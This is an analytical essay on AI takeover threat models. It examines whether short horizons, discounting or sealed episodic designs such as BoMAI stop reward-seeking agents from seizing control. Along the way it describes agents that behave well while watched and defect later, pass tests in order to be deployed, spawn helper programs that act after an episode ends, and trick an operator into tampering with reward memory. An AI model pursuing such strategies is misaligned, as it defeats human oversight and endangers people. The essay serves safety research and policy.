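The horizon appears in the next stage of the restatement, where Bengio and his co-authors describe training as maximizing the sum of expected rewards "from now to the end of times". An agent that maximizes this sum must keep anyone from turning off its computer and must maintain its supply of electricity and spare parts, which may mean controlling much of the economy.

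This is a longer horizon than the takeover step requires. In the illustration, an agent certain of the proximal model gains from a takeover with only 101 steps left. Designers also don't usually add up reward this way. They fix a lifetime, discount future reward, or divide the agent's life into episodes. It does not follow that agents with any of these ordinary sums are safe, though a reader who took the restatement literally might conclude that they are. Bengio and his co-authors treat the horizon as a matter of degree, listing planning only over a short horizon among the ways to limit an AI's ability to form complex and dangerous plans.

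### Whether a takeover pays in time

The fifth assumption, that a takeover is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough range of actions, includes no time limit. For an agent with N steps left, the argument needs the stronger assumption that a takeover is possible in fewer than N steps.

On Hear This Idea, Cohen found it hard to imagine this kind of trouble from an agent that optimizes its rewards only over the next hour, and the interviewer observed that it is quite hard to take over the world in an hour. But Cohen was "a bit nervous" about testing how farsighted an agent could safely be. He has good reason to be, because the time needed for a takeover, T, depends on how capable the agent is, what tools people give it, and how much of the world's infrastructure it can reach through a computer. So a horizon too short for one system to take over might be long enough for its successor.

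Preparation includes waiting, because an agent that expects people to stop it must behave well until its plan is ready. It gains from waiting only if it counts the later rewards. The agent also needs a long horizon to have a reason to go beyond simple tampering. Tampering alone is a poor long-term plan because people would switch the agent off. But if the agent's horizon ends before people can react, it loses no reward that it counts when they switch it off, so it has no reason to remove them.

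The sixth assumption, that an advanced agent can probably beat weaker opponents, is about ability. AIXI has the computing power to find a winning strategy no matter which rewards its designer tells it to count. But the horizon affects how good an agent's odds have to be before it tries to win.

A long horizon can make a takeover attempt worthwhile even for an agent that would almost certainly fail. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.8 per step and knows that people will switch it off after 10,000 steps. A successful takeover would give it 1 for every step within its horizon, and a failed one would give it nothing. Assume also that it must decide at the start and needs no time to prepare. Leaving people in charge is worth 0.8 × 10,000, or 8,000. If the horizon is also 10,000 steps, a successful takeover is worth 10,000, so the agent needs more than an 80 percent chance of success. If the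 horizon is a million steps, a chance just above 0.8 percent is enough.

This result depends on people eventually stopping the agent's reward. If they let the agent keep earning 0.8 forever, the required chance of success would stay at 80 percent for any horizon, because the gains and losses would grow in proportion.

### How much protection is worth

Once the agent controls what the camera sees, it can keep reducing the risk of losing that control. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter write that the agent will never stop trying to raise the chance that the camera sees a 1 "forevermore". The million-year precaution that Cohen described on the podcast raises the chance of maximal reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷.

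Suppose each step lasts a year and has a maximal reward of 1, and a loss would be permanent and is equally likely to come in any year. The precaution removes a risk of nine in ten million. On average, a loss would eliminate half of the million years' reward, or 500,000. The precaution is therefore worth 0.0000009 × 500,000 = 0.45, or more than five months of reward.

Suppose the agent's horizon is only ten steps, each a year long, and the dangers are unchanged. The chance of a loss within the horizon is then a hundred-thousandth of what it was over the full million years, and a loss would take away about five years of reward instead of 500,000. The precaution is worth about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ years of reward, which the agent earns in roughly a thousandth of a second. Making the horizon 100,000 times shorter makes the precaution about ten billion times less valuable, because it removes most of the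 chances for a loss as well as most of the reward at stake. Even if the entire one-in-a-million risk fell within those ten years, the precaution would be worth only about two minutes of reward.

These amounts are tiny but greater than zero. If protection worked at once and required giving up no reward, an agent that maximizes expected reward would choose it at either horizon. The horizon matters when the agent must give up some reward to get protection. Suppose that every tenfold reduction in risk requires giving up one day of reward. For the agent with a million-year horizon, the first reduction adds more than five months of expected reward, the second adds 16 days and the third adds about a day and a half. The fourth would add only about four hours, so the agent stops after three. The agent with a ten-year horizon chooses no protection.

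The claim that the agent never stops therefore requires either protection that doesn't reduce its reward or an infinite horizon. After a takeover, protection might well reduce reward very little, since keeping a 1 in front of a camera takes little effort. Cohen also points out that people think of spending energy as bad, but that it is unclear how designers would build this into an agent. Still, a defense that takes 20 years to build is worth nothing to an agent that counts only the next ten years of reward, even if building it doesn't reduce that reward.

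A catastrophe of the kind Cohen describes needs both a long horizon and the proximal model. A long horizon gives an agent a reason to protect something, and its model of reward determines whether it protects the camera or the things people care about. The other interviewer on the podcast asked Cohen which mattered more to the argument, the difference between the box and the camera or the worry that somebody might intervene later. Cohen replied that an agent convinced of the distal model might also seek power, but only to make sure that the world went well. If its reward came from a person who typed in how satisfied they were, it might not seek power at all, because the person might dislike a takeover.

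### Proposals to regulate long-term planners

The policy proposals of Cohen and his co-authors reflect this dependence on the horizon. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter suggested that governments could perhaps outlaw agents that use extensive computation to plan far ahead in settings where people are present. In the argument, long-term planning makes the test and the takeover worthwhile. Extensive computation is a proxy for capability, and the requirement that people be present would exempt a program that only plays simulated chess.

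*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argues that developers who make an AI system maximize its reward, and at some point withhold that reward, give it a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop. In the example of the agent that people will switch off after 10,000 steps, a risky takeover is attractive at a long horizon because the reward would otherwise end. The paper extends the warning from reinforcement learners to all "long-term planning agents", and proposes that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable ones and strictly control the resources needed to do so.

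The host of the Center for AI Policy interview read out their definition of a long-term planning agent: an algorithm designed to produce plans, which prefers one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Cohen called reinforcement learners with long horizons the central example in current research. He accepted that some agents that fit the definition would be harmless or even "magnificent", but said that nobody knows how to build those. He would relax the rules if researchers found a way to show that such agents were safe.

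Cohen and his co-authors want a ban because they doubt that tests would reveal the danger. Cohen explained in the interview that an agent that recognizes a test can work out that people will deploy it only if it passes, so it has a reason to behave. This reasoning also needs a horizon that extends beyond the test, because an agent that counts only the rewards it can get during the test gains nothing by passing. The case for banning agents instead of testing them is therefore strongest for long-term planners.

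The definition doesn't specify how long a "long" horizon is. By the argument's logic, the relevant length is the time a particular agent would need to take over. Regulators cannot measure that time, and it falls as agents become more capable. Cohen therefore relies on proxies for capability. He suggests that regulators list the abilities an agent would need to escape control and estimate the resources required to train such an agent. They could then set a limit on the computation used in training, which he calls a crude measure. He would exempt systems that purely imitate humans, and he expects the rules to also stop some harmless systems.

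Existing European rules use a model's training computation and don't test its planning horizon. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, explains that the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This count can't distinguish a system that plans for its next reply from one that plans for the next ten years. Developers of models above the threshold must assess and reduce the risks, but may still build them.

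In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) accepts the warning about long-term planners but objects to using training computation as the test. Recent agents get much of their reasoning ability from computation they do after training, while they work on a problem. Limiting this later computation would not work well either, because an agent can store its results for another run, and many copies can work in parallel. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row on its own. Osogami argues that developers can exclude individually harmful actions, but nobody can be sure that thousands or millions of optimized actions are safe in combination. In the simplest version of the limit, agents may take 100 actions in a row if experience shows that sequences of 99 carry very low risk.

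Regulators could check this limit more easily than a horizon, since an agent's actions are easy to observe and count. But it doesn't restrict which future rewards the agent considers, only how long it can work without people. An agent that considers the next million rewards but is allowed only 100 actions might use one of them to start a program that keeps working for it, like the helper agent that Cohen describes. Osogami's proposal would prevent this only if developers recognized that action as harmful and excluded it. A low limit would also stop a myopic agent from sorting a million parcels in a row, even though such an agent has no reason to prepare a takeover.

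Cohen (2026) still treats a short horizon as a remedy. *The loss of control of AI*, the abstract of his talk at the University of Maryland in March, lists myopia, pessimism and human imitation among the ways to solve the problem. He adds that these solutions seem unavoidably to make a system less capable, so countries will probably have to coordinate to avoid a race to the bottom.

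## Does steep discounting of future reward avoid the conclusion?

On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen conceded that an agent with a "pretty severe discount rate" should not try to take control of its reward. How severe depends on how long a takeover takes, how likely it is to succeed, and how much reward the agent loses while preparing. If it loses none, a perfect maximizer has a reason to take over even with very steep discounting, but the reason becomes so slight that a real agent might never act on it.

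### How large γ must be for a takeover to pay

Like the earlier illustration with N steps left, this one uses invented numbers, but here the agent runs with no fixed end. If the agent works honestly, doing its task and leaving the reward process alone, it earns h per step forever. The discounted total is h/(1 − γ), which is h times the sum of the discount weights.

Alternatively, the agent spends T steps preparing a takeover. It keeps working in the meantime, but less well, and earns h − c per step. The attempt then succeeds with probability q, which brings a reward of 1 at every later step, or fails, which brings 0 forever. The first T steps hold a share 1 − γ^T of the total weight and the later steps hold the remaining γ^T, so the takeover plan is worth

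[(h − c)(1 − γ^T) + qγ^T] / (1 − γ)

This exceeds h/(1 − γ) when

γ^T > c/(q − h + c)

as long as q is greater than h. If q is no greater than h, a takeover never beats honest work, because the agent expects no more reward per step after the attempt than it already gets.

Let h = 0.8, q = 0.95, c = 0.05 and T = 1,000. The right-hand side is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, so γ must exceed the thousandth root of 0.25, which is about 0.9986. This corresponds to an effective horizon of about 720 steps. An agent with γ = 0.99 works honestly, and one with γ = 0.999 prepares a takeover.

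The threshold of 720 steps is shorter than the 1,000 steps of preparation because, at that horizon, a quarter of the weight still lies beyond step 1,000. That quarter, times an expected gain of 0.15 per step, balances the other three quarters times a loss of 0.05. An agent with an effective horizon of 900 steps would therefore still choose to prepare, even if its designer picked that horizon expecting it to ignore anything that takes 1,000 steps.

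The required horizon is roughly T divided by the natural logarithm of (q − h + c)/c, so it grows in proportion to T. If a more capable agent could prepare in 100 steps, the required horizon would fall to about 73 steps. The loss c has a weaker effect, as the table shows for T = 1,000.

| Reward lost per step during preparation (c) | Share of weight needed after step 1,000 | γ must exceed | Effective horizon must exceed |
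|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (all of it) | 0.84 | 0.9998 | 5,800 steps |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.9986 | 720 steps |
| 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.9966 | 290 steps |
| 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.988 | 84 steps |
| 10⁻¹² | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 0.975 | 39 steps |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 step |

Making the loss 50,000 times smaller, from 0.05 to one millionth, shortens the required horizon by a factor of less than nine. Steep discounting therefore works well against any takeover that causes the agent some loss, even a tiny one.

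Steep discounting also makes the agent less willing to gamble. The agent that people will switch off after 10,000 steps needed only about a 0.8 percent chance of success for the gamble to be worthwhile when it counted a million steps equally. With an effective horizon of 720 steps, it would put about a millionth of its weight on the steps after the switch-off, so it would need a chance of almost exactly 80 percent.

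Steep discounting also gives an agent that is unsure where its reward comes from less reason to find out. With the earlier numbers for the test between the two models, an agent with γ = 0.9 would value the test at about five millionths of a unit of reward, far less than the half unit it would give up to run the test.

### When preparation costs nothing

If c = 0, the condition becomes γ^T > 0. Every γ above zero satisfies it, no matter how long the preparation takes, because a geometric weight shrinks at every step but never reaches zero. A perfect maximizer would therefore choose the takeover whether γ is 0.9 or 0.1. If γ = 0, the two plans tie, and the agent's goal doesn't determine which one it picks.

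An agent with idle time between tasks might be able to prepare for a takeover without giving up any immediate reward. Earning its operators' trust or getting access to more tools may also help the agent do its job better and put it in a better position to take over. It would take such actions at any γ, even zero, for the immediate reward.

Designers could try to keep c above zero by subtracting a little reward for the computation the agent uses. According to the table, a penalty that took away a millionth of a unit more per step for preparation than for honest work would deter any agent with an effective horizon under 84 steps. But the penalty has to apply to preparation wherever it happens, including on computers that the designers don't monitor.

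Even if the agent loses no reward by pursuing a takeover, the advantage of a takeover is extremely small when γ is low. For γ = 0.9, reward at step 1,000 has a weight of 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶. Honest work is worth 8 in total, and the takeover is worth about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁶ more. AIXI has unlimited computing power and would act on this difference, but a planner on a real computer would have trouble detecting it.

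The first difficulty is that computer arithmetic can round away very small numbers. The usual 64-bit floating-point format keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding 3 × 10⁻⁴⁶ to 8 gives 8. In the 32-bit format, 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰ itself rounds to zero.

Planners also look only a limited number of steps ahead. For γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 1 percent, the formula in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an effective horizon of 44 steps, so a planner that accepts this error can ignore step 1,000.

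A planner that estimates values by simulating random futures faces a worse problem, because its error shrinks only with the square root of the number of simulations. If total reward varied by about 1 between simulations, the planner would need roughly 10⁹² simulations to detect the difference. Even a planner whose estimates were accurate to 1 percent would need an effective horizon above about 340 steps to detect the advantage of a takeover that sacrificed no reward.

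There is some experimental evidence that an agent's behaviour depends on its planner as well as its discount function. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested several discount functions on an agent that already knew its simple environment. The agent planned by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many futures and explores the promising ones further. It behaved as theory predicts, provided the researchers chose suitable settings for the search.

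Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove in *Time Consistent Discounting* that rounding errors in the discount weights reduce an agent's discounted reward only slightly, as does ignoring everything beyond a fixed depth if the depth is large enough. A real planner could still behave differently from the ideal one, because the theorem limits only how much reward the agent loses. An agent that ignores the free takeover loses only 3 × 10⁻⁴⁶, so by this measure honest work and a takeover are almost equally good policies.

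An agent might also recognize that the takeover is better without computing any sums, just as a person can prefer a plan that gives up nothing now and leaves them better off later without working out exactly how much the later benefit counts. An agent that reasoned this way, or that used later rewards to break ties, would prefer the takeover at any γ above zero. So when the takeover sacrifices no immediate reward, steep discounting protects people only as long as the agent compares plans by rough numerical estimates, and designers may not be able to count on that as agents improve.

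### How long a step lasts

γ applies once per step, so the threshold of 720 steps is 72 seconds for an agent that acts ten times a second and almost two years for one that acts once a day.

Suppose a takeover needs a year of real time, because it depends on people and factories that work at their own speed. With the other numbers unchanged, the agent needs an effective horizon of about 260 days, whatever the length of its steps. This requires a γ above 0.996 if the agent takes one step a day, and above 0.99999995 if it takes one step a second. An agent with γ = 0.9999 would therefore attempt the takeover with daily steps, which give it an effective horizon of 27 years, but not with one-second steps, which give it less than three hours. A legal limit on γ would accomplish little unless it also fixed the length of a step.

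If a designer makes an agent's steps n times shorter, γ must be replaced by its nth root to keep the same horizon in real time. For example, 0.99 per day equals about 0.9996 per hour. Leaving γ unchanged shortens the horizon in real time. This helps against a takeover that has to wait for factories. It doesn't help if the preparation is mostly computing, such as searching for flaws in software, because the preparation still takes the same number of steps.

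Discounting once per action creates another problem when actions can take a long time. If one action is to start a program and wait until it finishes, the agent could spend a month preparing in a single step. With T = 1, γ = 0.9 satisfies the condition even if the agent gives up all its reward during that step, because 0.8/0.95 is only about 0.84. Discounting by the clock instead of by the action would avoid this problem.

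### Weights that depend on delay in other ways

The threshold generalizes to other ways of discounting. A takeover is worthwhile when the share of the total weight that falls after the first T steps exceeds c/(q − h + c). For geometric discounting, this share is γ^T. Under other rules, it can shrink much more slowly as T grows.

People don't seem to discount geometrically. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) cites many experiments whose results don't fit a constant discount factor. For example, Lattimore and Hutter write that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow when the time comes. Hyperbolic discounting can produce this reversal. It gives a reward d steps away a weight of 1/(1 + κd), where κ determines how quickly the weights fall. With κ = 1, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about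 0.001, compared with about 10⁻⁴⁶ under geometric discounting with γ = 0.9.

Geometric discounting can be read as assuming a fixed chance, 1 − γ, that the rewards end at each step. Some researchers explain other discount functions as uncertainty about that chance. Suppose an agent thinks the chance is equally likely to be 10 percent or 0.01 percent. A reward 1,000 steps away would have a weight of about 10⁻⁴⁶ in the first case and 0.90 in the second, which average to 0.45. At long delays, almost all the weight comes from the lower chance, so an agent that averages a steep discount with a shallow one does not steeply discount the distant rewards that matter for a takeover.

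Non-geometric discounting can also make an agent keep changing its plans. Lattimore and Hutter call a discount rule time-inconsistent if the plans that maximize discounted reward change as time passes. They show that geometric discounting is the only time-consistent rule among those in which a reward's weight depends only on its delay.

In their example, an agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward grows while the agent waits, from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. An agent that always counts only the current step and the next one plans to wait one step for the larger reward. At the next step it makes the same plan again, so it waits forever and gets nothing. An agent that discounts geometrically with γ = 0.9 would collect 3/4 at the third step.

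A hyperbolic agent could postpone a takeover in the same way. Suppose that starting one loses the agent 1 unit of reward immediately and gains it 10 units twenty steps later. With κ = 1, the agent won't start now, because the discounted gain is only 10/21, or about 0.48, which is less than the immediate loss. Its best plan is to start in eight steps, when the discounted loss is 1/9 and the discounted gain is 10/29. The same calculation applies at every step, so the agent always plans to start eight steps later and never does.

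This would be poor protection against a capable agent, because the agent could anticipate its own delays. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent that expects to become short-sighted for a while may benefit from giving something up to commit itself in advance. For example, it might launch a program now that begins the takeover later without further input from the agent. They also analyze an agent that treats its future selves as other players in a game. If the two-step agent in the growing-reward example reasoned this way, it would collect at the first or second step instead of waiting forever.

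### Horizons that grow with age or never end

An agent can use non-geometric weights and still keep to its plans if each weight is tied to a fixed step of its life. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* gives an example in which step k has a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)). At step k, half of the remaining weight falls in the next k steps, so the agent's effective horizon grows in proportion to its age. Hutter finds this rule somewhat appealing because it requires no arbitrary time scale and because people aged k years perhaps don't usually plan more than k years ahead.

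A growing horizon is a problem for safety because the agent can work honestly for a long time before it seizes control of its reward. At step k, the share of weight that lies more than T steps ahead is k/(k + T). With the numbers from the first illustration, an immediate takeover beats a lifetime of honest work only when this share exceeds 0.25, which first happens at step 334. Waiting longer is better still, because an earlier takeover would sacrifice reward during the early steps, which have large weights. The agent's best plan is to work honestly until step 1,000 and then begin the takeover. Because the discounting rule is consistent over time, the agent can adopt this plan at step 1 and keep to it. Operators who watched it for 900 steps would see only good work, and it would later stop working honestly without any change to its program.

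Hutter considers several other horizons for AIXI. Designers usually don't know the agent's lifetime, and geometric discounting removes the need to know it but introduces another arbitrary time scale, 1/(1 − γ). Hutter is also uneasy, on theoretical grounds, about limiting the horizon to a multiple of the agent's age. He favors a "universal" discount, in which the weight of step k is halved for every bit in the shortest program that outputs k. The effective horizon then grows faster than any computable function, so the agent would eventually give the future enough weight to make a takeover of any length worthwhile, as long as q exceeds h.

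Removing the limit leads to strange behavior, which Hutter summarizes as "Immortal agents are lazy." He imagines an agent that can take l days of holiday after working √l days in a row. It gets a reward of 1 for each day of holiday and 0 for each day of work. With a lifetime of 110 days, it does best to work for 10 days and then rest for 100. The longer its lifetime, the longer it should work first. With an infinite lifetime, it works forever and receives no reward.

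An agent that doesn't discount future reward and has no last step might likewise postpone a takeover forever, if waiting always improved its chances a little. But it could keep gathering resources while it waited, and a designer who wanted a useful agent would have to fix the fault that made it wait.

An agent that maximizes long-run average reward doesn't favor any particular period, but the rewards from any finite number of steps don't affect that average. Hutter points out that the agent could do anything for the first k cycles and get the same average, as long as it could still act optimally afterwards. In the takeover illustration, T and c drop out of the condition, leaving q > h.

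Hutter was unsure how much the choice of horizon matters. He thought it might be unimportant as long as the horizon was very long and simple to describe, or it might be a central question for any system that plans. He was concerned with how well the agent performs, but the choice matters a great deal for whether the agent seizes control of its reward. In the illustration, the same agent works honestly at γ = 0.99 and attempts a takeover at γ = 0.999.

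Recent theory handles short horizons more easily than growing ones. Kim and Lee extend their results on universal agents to consistent discount sequences that decay faster than a geometric sequence. Hutter's discount sequences with growing horizons fall outside this class, because the ratio of each weight to the one before it approaches 1.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove about γ near 1

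The takeover illustration assumes that a takeover is possible and brings more reward than honest work. Some theorists have tried to show that gaining power is useful for most goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that move among a finite number of states, receive a reward that depends only on the current state, and follow the best possible policy for their γ.

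They define the power of a state as the reward that an optimal agent could go on to earn from it, averaged over many possible reward functions and scaled so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can reach either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

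The theorems concern what "most" reward functions favor. A reward function can be rearranged by changing which states get which rewards. An action tends to be optimal if, for every reward function, at least as many of the possible rearrangements favor that action as favor the alternative.

Turner and colleagues show that, for every discount factor γ, an action tends to be optimal if it leaves the agent all the options another action would, apart from the names of the states, plus some extra ones. But the two sets of options have to match exactly, and they acknowledge that few environments satisfy this. The preference for more options also disappears when γ = 0, because the agent then considers only the next state. If the states' rewards are drawn from the same distribution, the branch with more options is no more likely to be the best choice.

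The shutdown result applies to many more environments, but Turner and colleagues prove it only for agents that maximize average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. Such agents tend to end up in the larger of two sets of long-run outcomes. If shutdown is a single state with no exit, it is the smallest possible set, so they tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open. The best policy for most reward functions therefore avoids the ghost, even though most of these functions are very different from the game's real score.

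The proofs cover less when γ is slightly below 1. Turner and colleagues show that power changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. How close γ must be depends on the environment. In the takeover illustration, the agent's choice changes at γ = 0.9986 if preparation takes 1,000 steps and at γ = 0.986 if it takes 100.

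An action that leads to more power is also not always optimal. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. The first action is a detour, worth taking only if the agent wants what the extra option offers. They leave the connection between what is optimal at γ = 1 and just below it to future work. Their statement that agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at others' expense is a conjecture.

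These theorems support only part of the 2022 argument. The agents in them know their environment and their reward function, so they don't have to choose between proximal and distal models. An agent certain of the distal model could avoid shutdown for the same reason as one that wanted to control a camera. Turner and colleagues also caution that real tasks usually hide part of the environment from the agent, that trained policies are rarely optimal, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

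### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such theorems reveal much about real agents. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that the case for catastrophe needs the strong claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue certain aims so far as to permanently disempower humanity. It isn't enough that power would be useful to them. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught.

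Turner and colleagues prove that agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown, which is much weaker than proving that they tend to accumulate resources. Thorstad observes that Turner and colleagues don't argue at length for the stronger claim when γ is near 1. Disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, for instance by leaving fewer other agents to interact with. And an agent that values its options may not value them enough to cause a catastrophe.

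Thorstad also objects to counting rearranged reward functions. People choose what to reward, and usually try to choose well, so the number of bad alternatives doesn't show how likely a bad result is. A person who meets an old lady could help her, mug her, insult her or murder her, and most ways of rearranging the moral values of these actions would rank something other than helping highest. That gives us no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to harm her.

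A thought experiment called Dreamland illustrates the problem with counting states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains more options than the rest of the environment, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going in. Defenders of the theorem could reply that a sophisticated agent would see Dreamland as equivalent to shutdown, but then the number of states would no longer predict what agents do. If they instead accept that agents would go in, they must also accept that designers have an easy way to make agents harmless.

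Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume agents clever enough to defeat humanity but model their thinking with simple reinforcement learning, which psychologists consider inadequate even as a model of human thinking. He adds that the theorems leave out moral understanding and motivation, although existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgments.

The objection about counting has little force against the 2022 argument, which doesn't count reward functions. Cohen's magic box already supplies the best reward that designers could choose, and the agent still has an incentive to control what the camera sees. Dreamland wouldn't appeal to this agent unless the camera saw a 1 there. The objection that the agent needs a reason to go as far as causing a catastrophe is more relevant. Cohen's reason is that more protection always makes future reward a little safer, but the strength of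 that reason depends on how much the agent values future reward.

Thorstad also examines an older theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which this dependence on the future is easy to miss. In their model, an agent allocates resources among regions of the universe. It strips a region it doesn't care about whenever it can do so without a net loss and use the proceeds to do better elsewhere. If it cares about the region a limited amount, it still strips it when the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there. The agent sums value over a finite number of steps without discounting, so a gain at the last step counts as much as a loss at the first. With γ = 0.9, a gain that arrived 100 steps after the loss would have to be almost 40,000 times as large to make up for it. The exception is when the agent loses nothing it values by stripping the region, because then any later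 gain is enough, however heavily discounted.

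## Does limiting the agent to one episode at a time avoid it?

An agent that discounts future reward still gives every later step some weight, so it prefers a takeover that sacrifices nothing, if only slightly. If the agent counts only the reward within one episode, a takeover that finishes after the episode ends is worth nothing to it, however much reward would follow.

In the discounting illustration, honest work earns 0.8 per step. A takeover needs 1,000 steps of preparation, which earns 0.05 less per step, and the attempt then brings an expected 0.95 per step. With these numbers, an agent that counts all the rewards in its episode equally gains from the takeover only if the episode lasts more than 1,333 steps. Even if the preparation loses no reward, the episode must last more than 1,000 steps.

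In a shorter episode, the free takeover and honest work serve the agent's goal equally well, so the goal gives it no reason to prepare a takeover or to avoid one. The designer also has to know how long a takeover would take. If a more capable agent could prepare in 100 steps, any episode of more than 133 steps would be too long.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), a design that doesn't rely on such an estimate. The agent's actions cannot affect the outside world until its episode is over, so even the fastest takeover would come too late to affect that episode's reward.

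### A sealed room with the operator inside

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a text reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while its one door is shut. To leave, the operator presses a button. The program then fills the remaining steps of the episode with rewards of 0 and blank observations before the door opens. An operator starts the next episode, which locks the door again. A time limit ensures that every episode ends.

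In the classic thought experiment about boxing an AI, the person who talks to it sits outside the box. Cohen said on Hear This Idea that this leaves "a massive hole", because the AI can act on the world through that person. BoMAI's operator can act on the world only after leaving the room, and leaving ends the episode.

The safety argument is that BoMAI chooses its actions only for the current episode's reward and can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room. By then it has received all of that episode's reward, so changing the outside world can't help it. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "unambitious" if it has nothing to gain in this way from changing the outside world. Such an agent might still seek power over things inside the room.

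The operator is there to judge work that needs a person's judgment, such as a research proposal, not to act as a guard. A program could replace the operator for tasks that it can score. The design makes the agent somewhat less useful, since people outside benefit only from what the operator understands and takes out of the room.

### Learning from the past without valuing the future

At each step, BoMAI maximizes the expected sum of the rewards that remain in the current episode, which lasts m steps. It calculates this sum with a model of the world, which it selects at the start of the episode and uses to plan the whole episode. To select the model, it multiplies each candidate's prior weight by the probability that the candidate assigned to the observations and rewards of all earlier episodes, then picks the candidate with the highest result.

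In episode 500, the agent can draw on records of the previous 499 episodes while giving no weight to episode 501. When an interviewer on Hear This Idea suggested that short training periods would limit how capable the agent could become, Cohen answered that the agent doesn't have to start each episode from zero knowledge.

AIXI averages over all the models that fit its history, but BoMAI plans with only the most probable one. This matters because so many plans tie for reward within an episode. Suppose an agent assigns a one-in-a-trillion probability to a model in which some event outside the room raises its reward. If it averaged over models, it would prefer a plan that causes this event to an otherwise equal plan that doesn't, whereas BoMAI would ignore the unlikely model.

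An agent that values only the current episode has no reason to gather information for later ones. If one style of answer earns it 0.6, it won't risk a bad episode to find a style that would earn 0.9 from then on. BoMAI therefore leaves exploration to a second person, the mentor, who chooses all the actions in certain episodes. Before each episode, the program calculates how much it would expect to learn about the world and about the mentor's behavior if the mentor were in charge. It then calls the mentor with probability

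p = min(1, η × expected information gain)

where η is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Reward plays no part in this rule.

In the online post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), Cohen explained that a person does the exploring because an agent that explored out of sheer curiosity would eventually have to try killing everyone, in case this turned out to be "a weird cheat code".

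A commenter on the post asked whether the agent in episode 117 might trade favors with the agent in episodes 116 and 118, which would amount to pursuing a long-term goal. Cohen replied that BoMAI considers only the causal effects of its actions. As long as its model treats the rewards of past episodes as final, a favor in episode 118 comes too late to raise the reward of episode 117.

### Guarantees about exploration and reward

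The theorems about BoMAI's performance assume that it gives some weight, however small, to the true description of the world and to the mentor's true policy. To guarantee this, BoMAI would have to consider something like every computable function, and simulate the entire world along with a vast number of alternatives. Nobody can run such a program, so BoMAI, like AIXI, is a theoretical agent. Cohen and colleagues hope developers can later build its safety features into practical agents.

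One theorem limits exploration. If pᵢ is the probability of calling the mentor in episode i, then

E[p₀² + p₁² + p₂² + …] < ∞

The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so it can expect to gain only finite information in total. Its expected information gain in an episode is at least p times what it would expect to learn from the mentor. Since p is at most η times what it would expect to learn from the mentor, the gain is at least p²/η. The sum of p² over all episodes must therefore be finite.

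The probability of calling the mentor therefore tends to zero, although the calls may never stop. For example, if the probability in episode i were 1/i, the squares of the probabilities would add up to about 1.64, but the agent would still call the mentor, on average, about 14 times in the first million episodes and 28 times in the first trillion.

Another theorem compares rewards. With probability 1,

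lim inf (V_BoMAI − V_mentor) ≥ 0

where each V is the expected reward for the next episode, given the history so far. In other words, for any margin, however small, BoMAI falls short of the mentor by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes. The proof shows that BoMAI's predictions become accurate both for its own plans and for what would happen if the mentor acted. From then on, the plan with the highest predicted reward must do about as well as the mentor or better.

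Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to become vastly superhuman, because no person learns everything they could from their observations. The theorem doesn't prove this, but if they are right, the room has to contain an agent far more capable than its operator.

### Why a locked door is not enough

The safety argument describes the actual room, but BoMAI acts on a model it has learned. The rewards of a finished episode still exist as numbers in the computer's memory, and somebody could change them after the door opens. BoMAI can therefore model its reward either as the number the operator enters or as the number the memory ends up holding. If nobody has ever changed the memory, both models fit every past reward, just as the distal and proximal models did in the magic box example.

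An agent that adopted the second model might trick the operator into starting a process after leaving, so that the memory would eventually show maximal rewards for the current episode. The agent would then have a reason to seek power outside the walls, even though it cares only about the current episode and no signal has escaped through them. Ending the episode protects people only if the agent believes that nothing afterwards can change that episode's rewards.

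### A prior that penalizes memory

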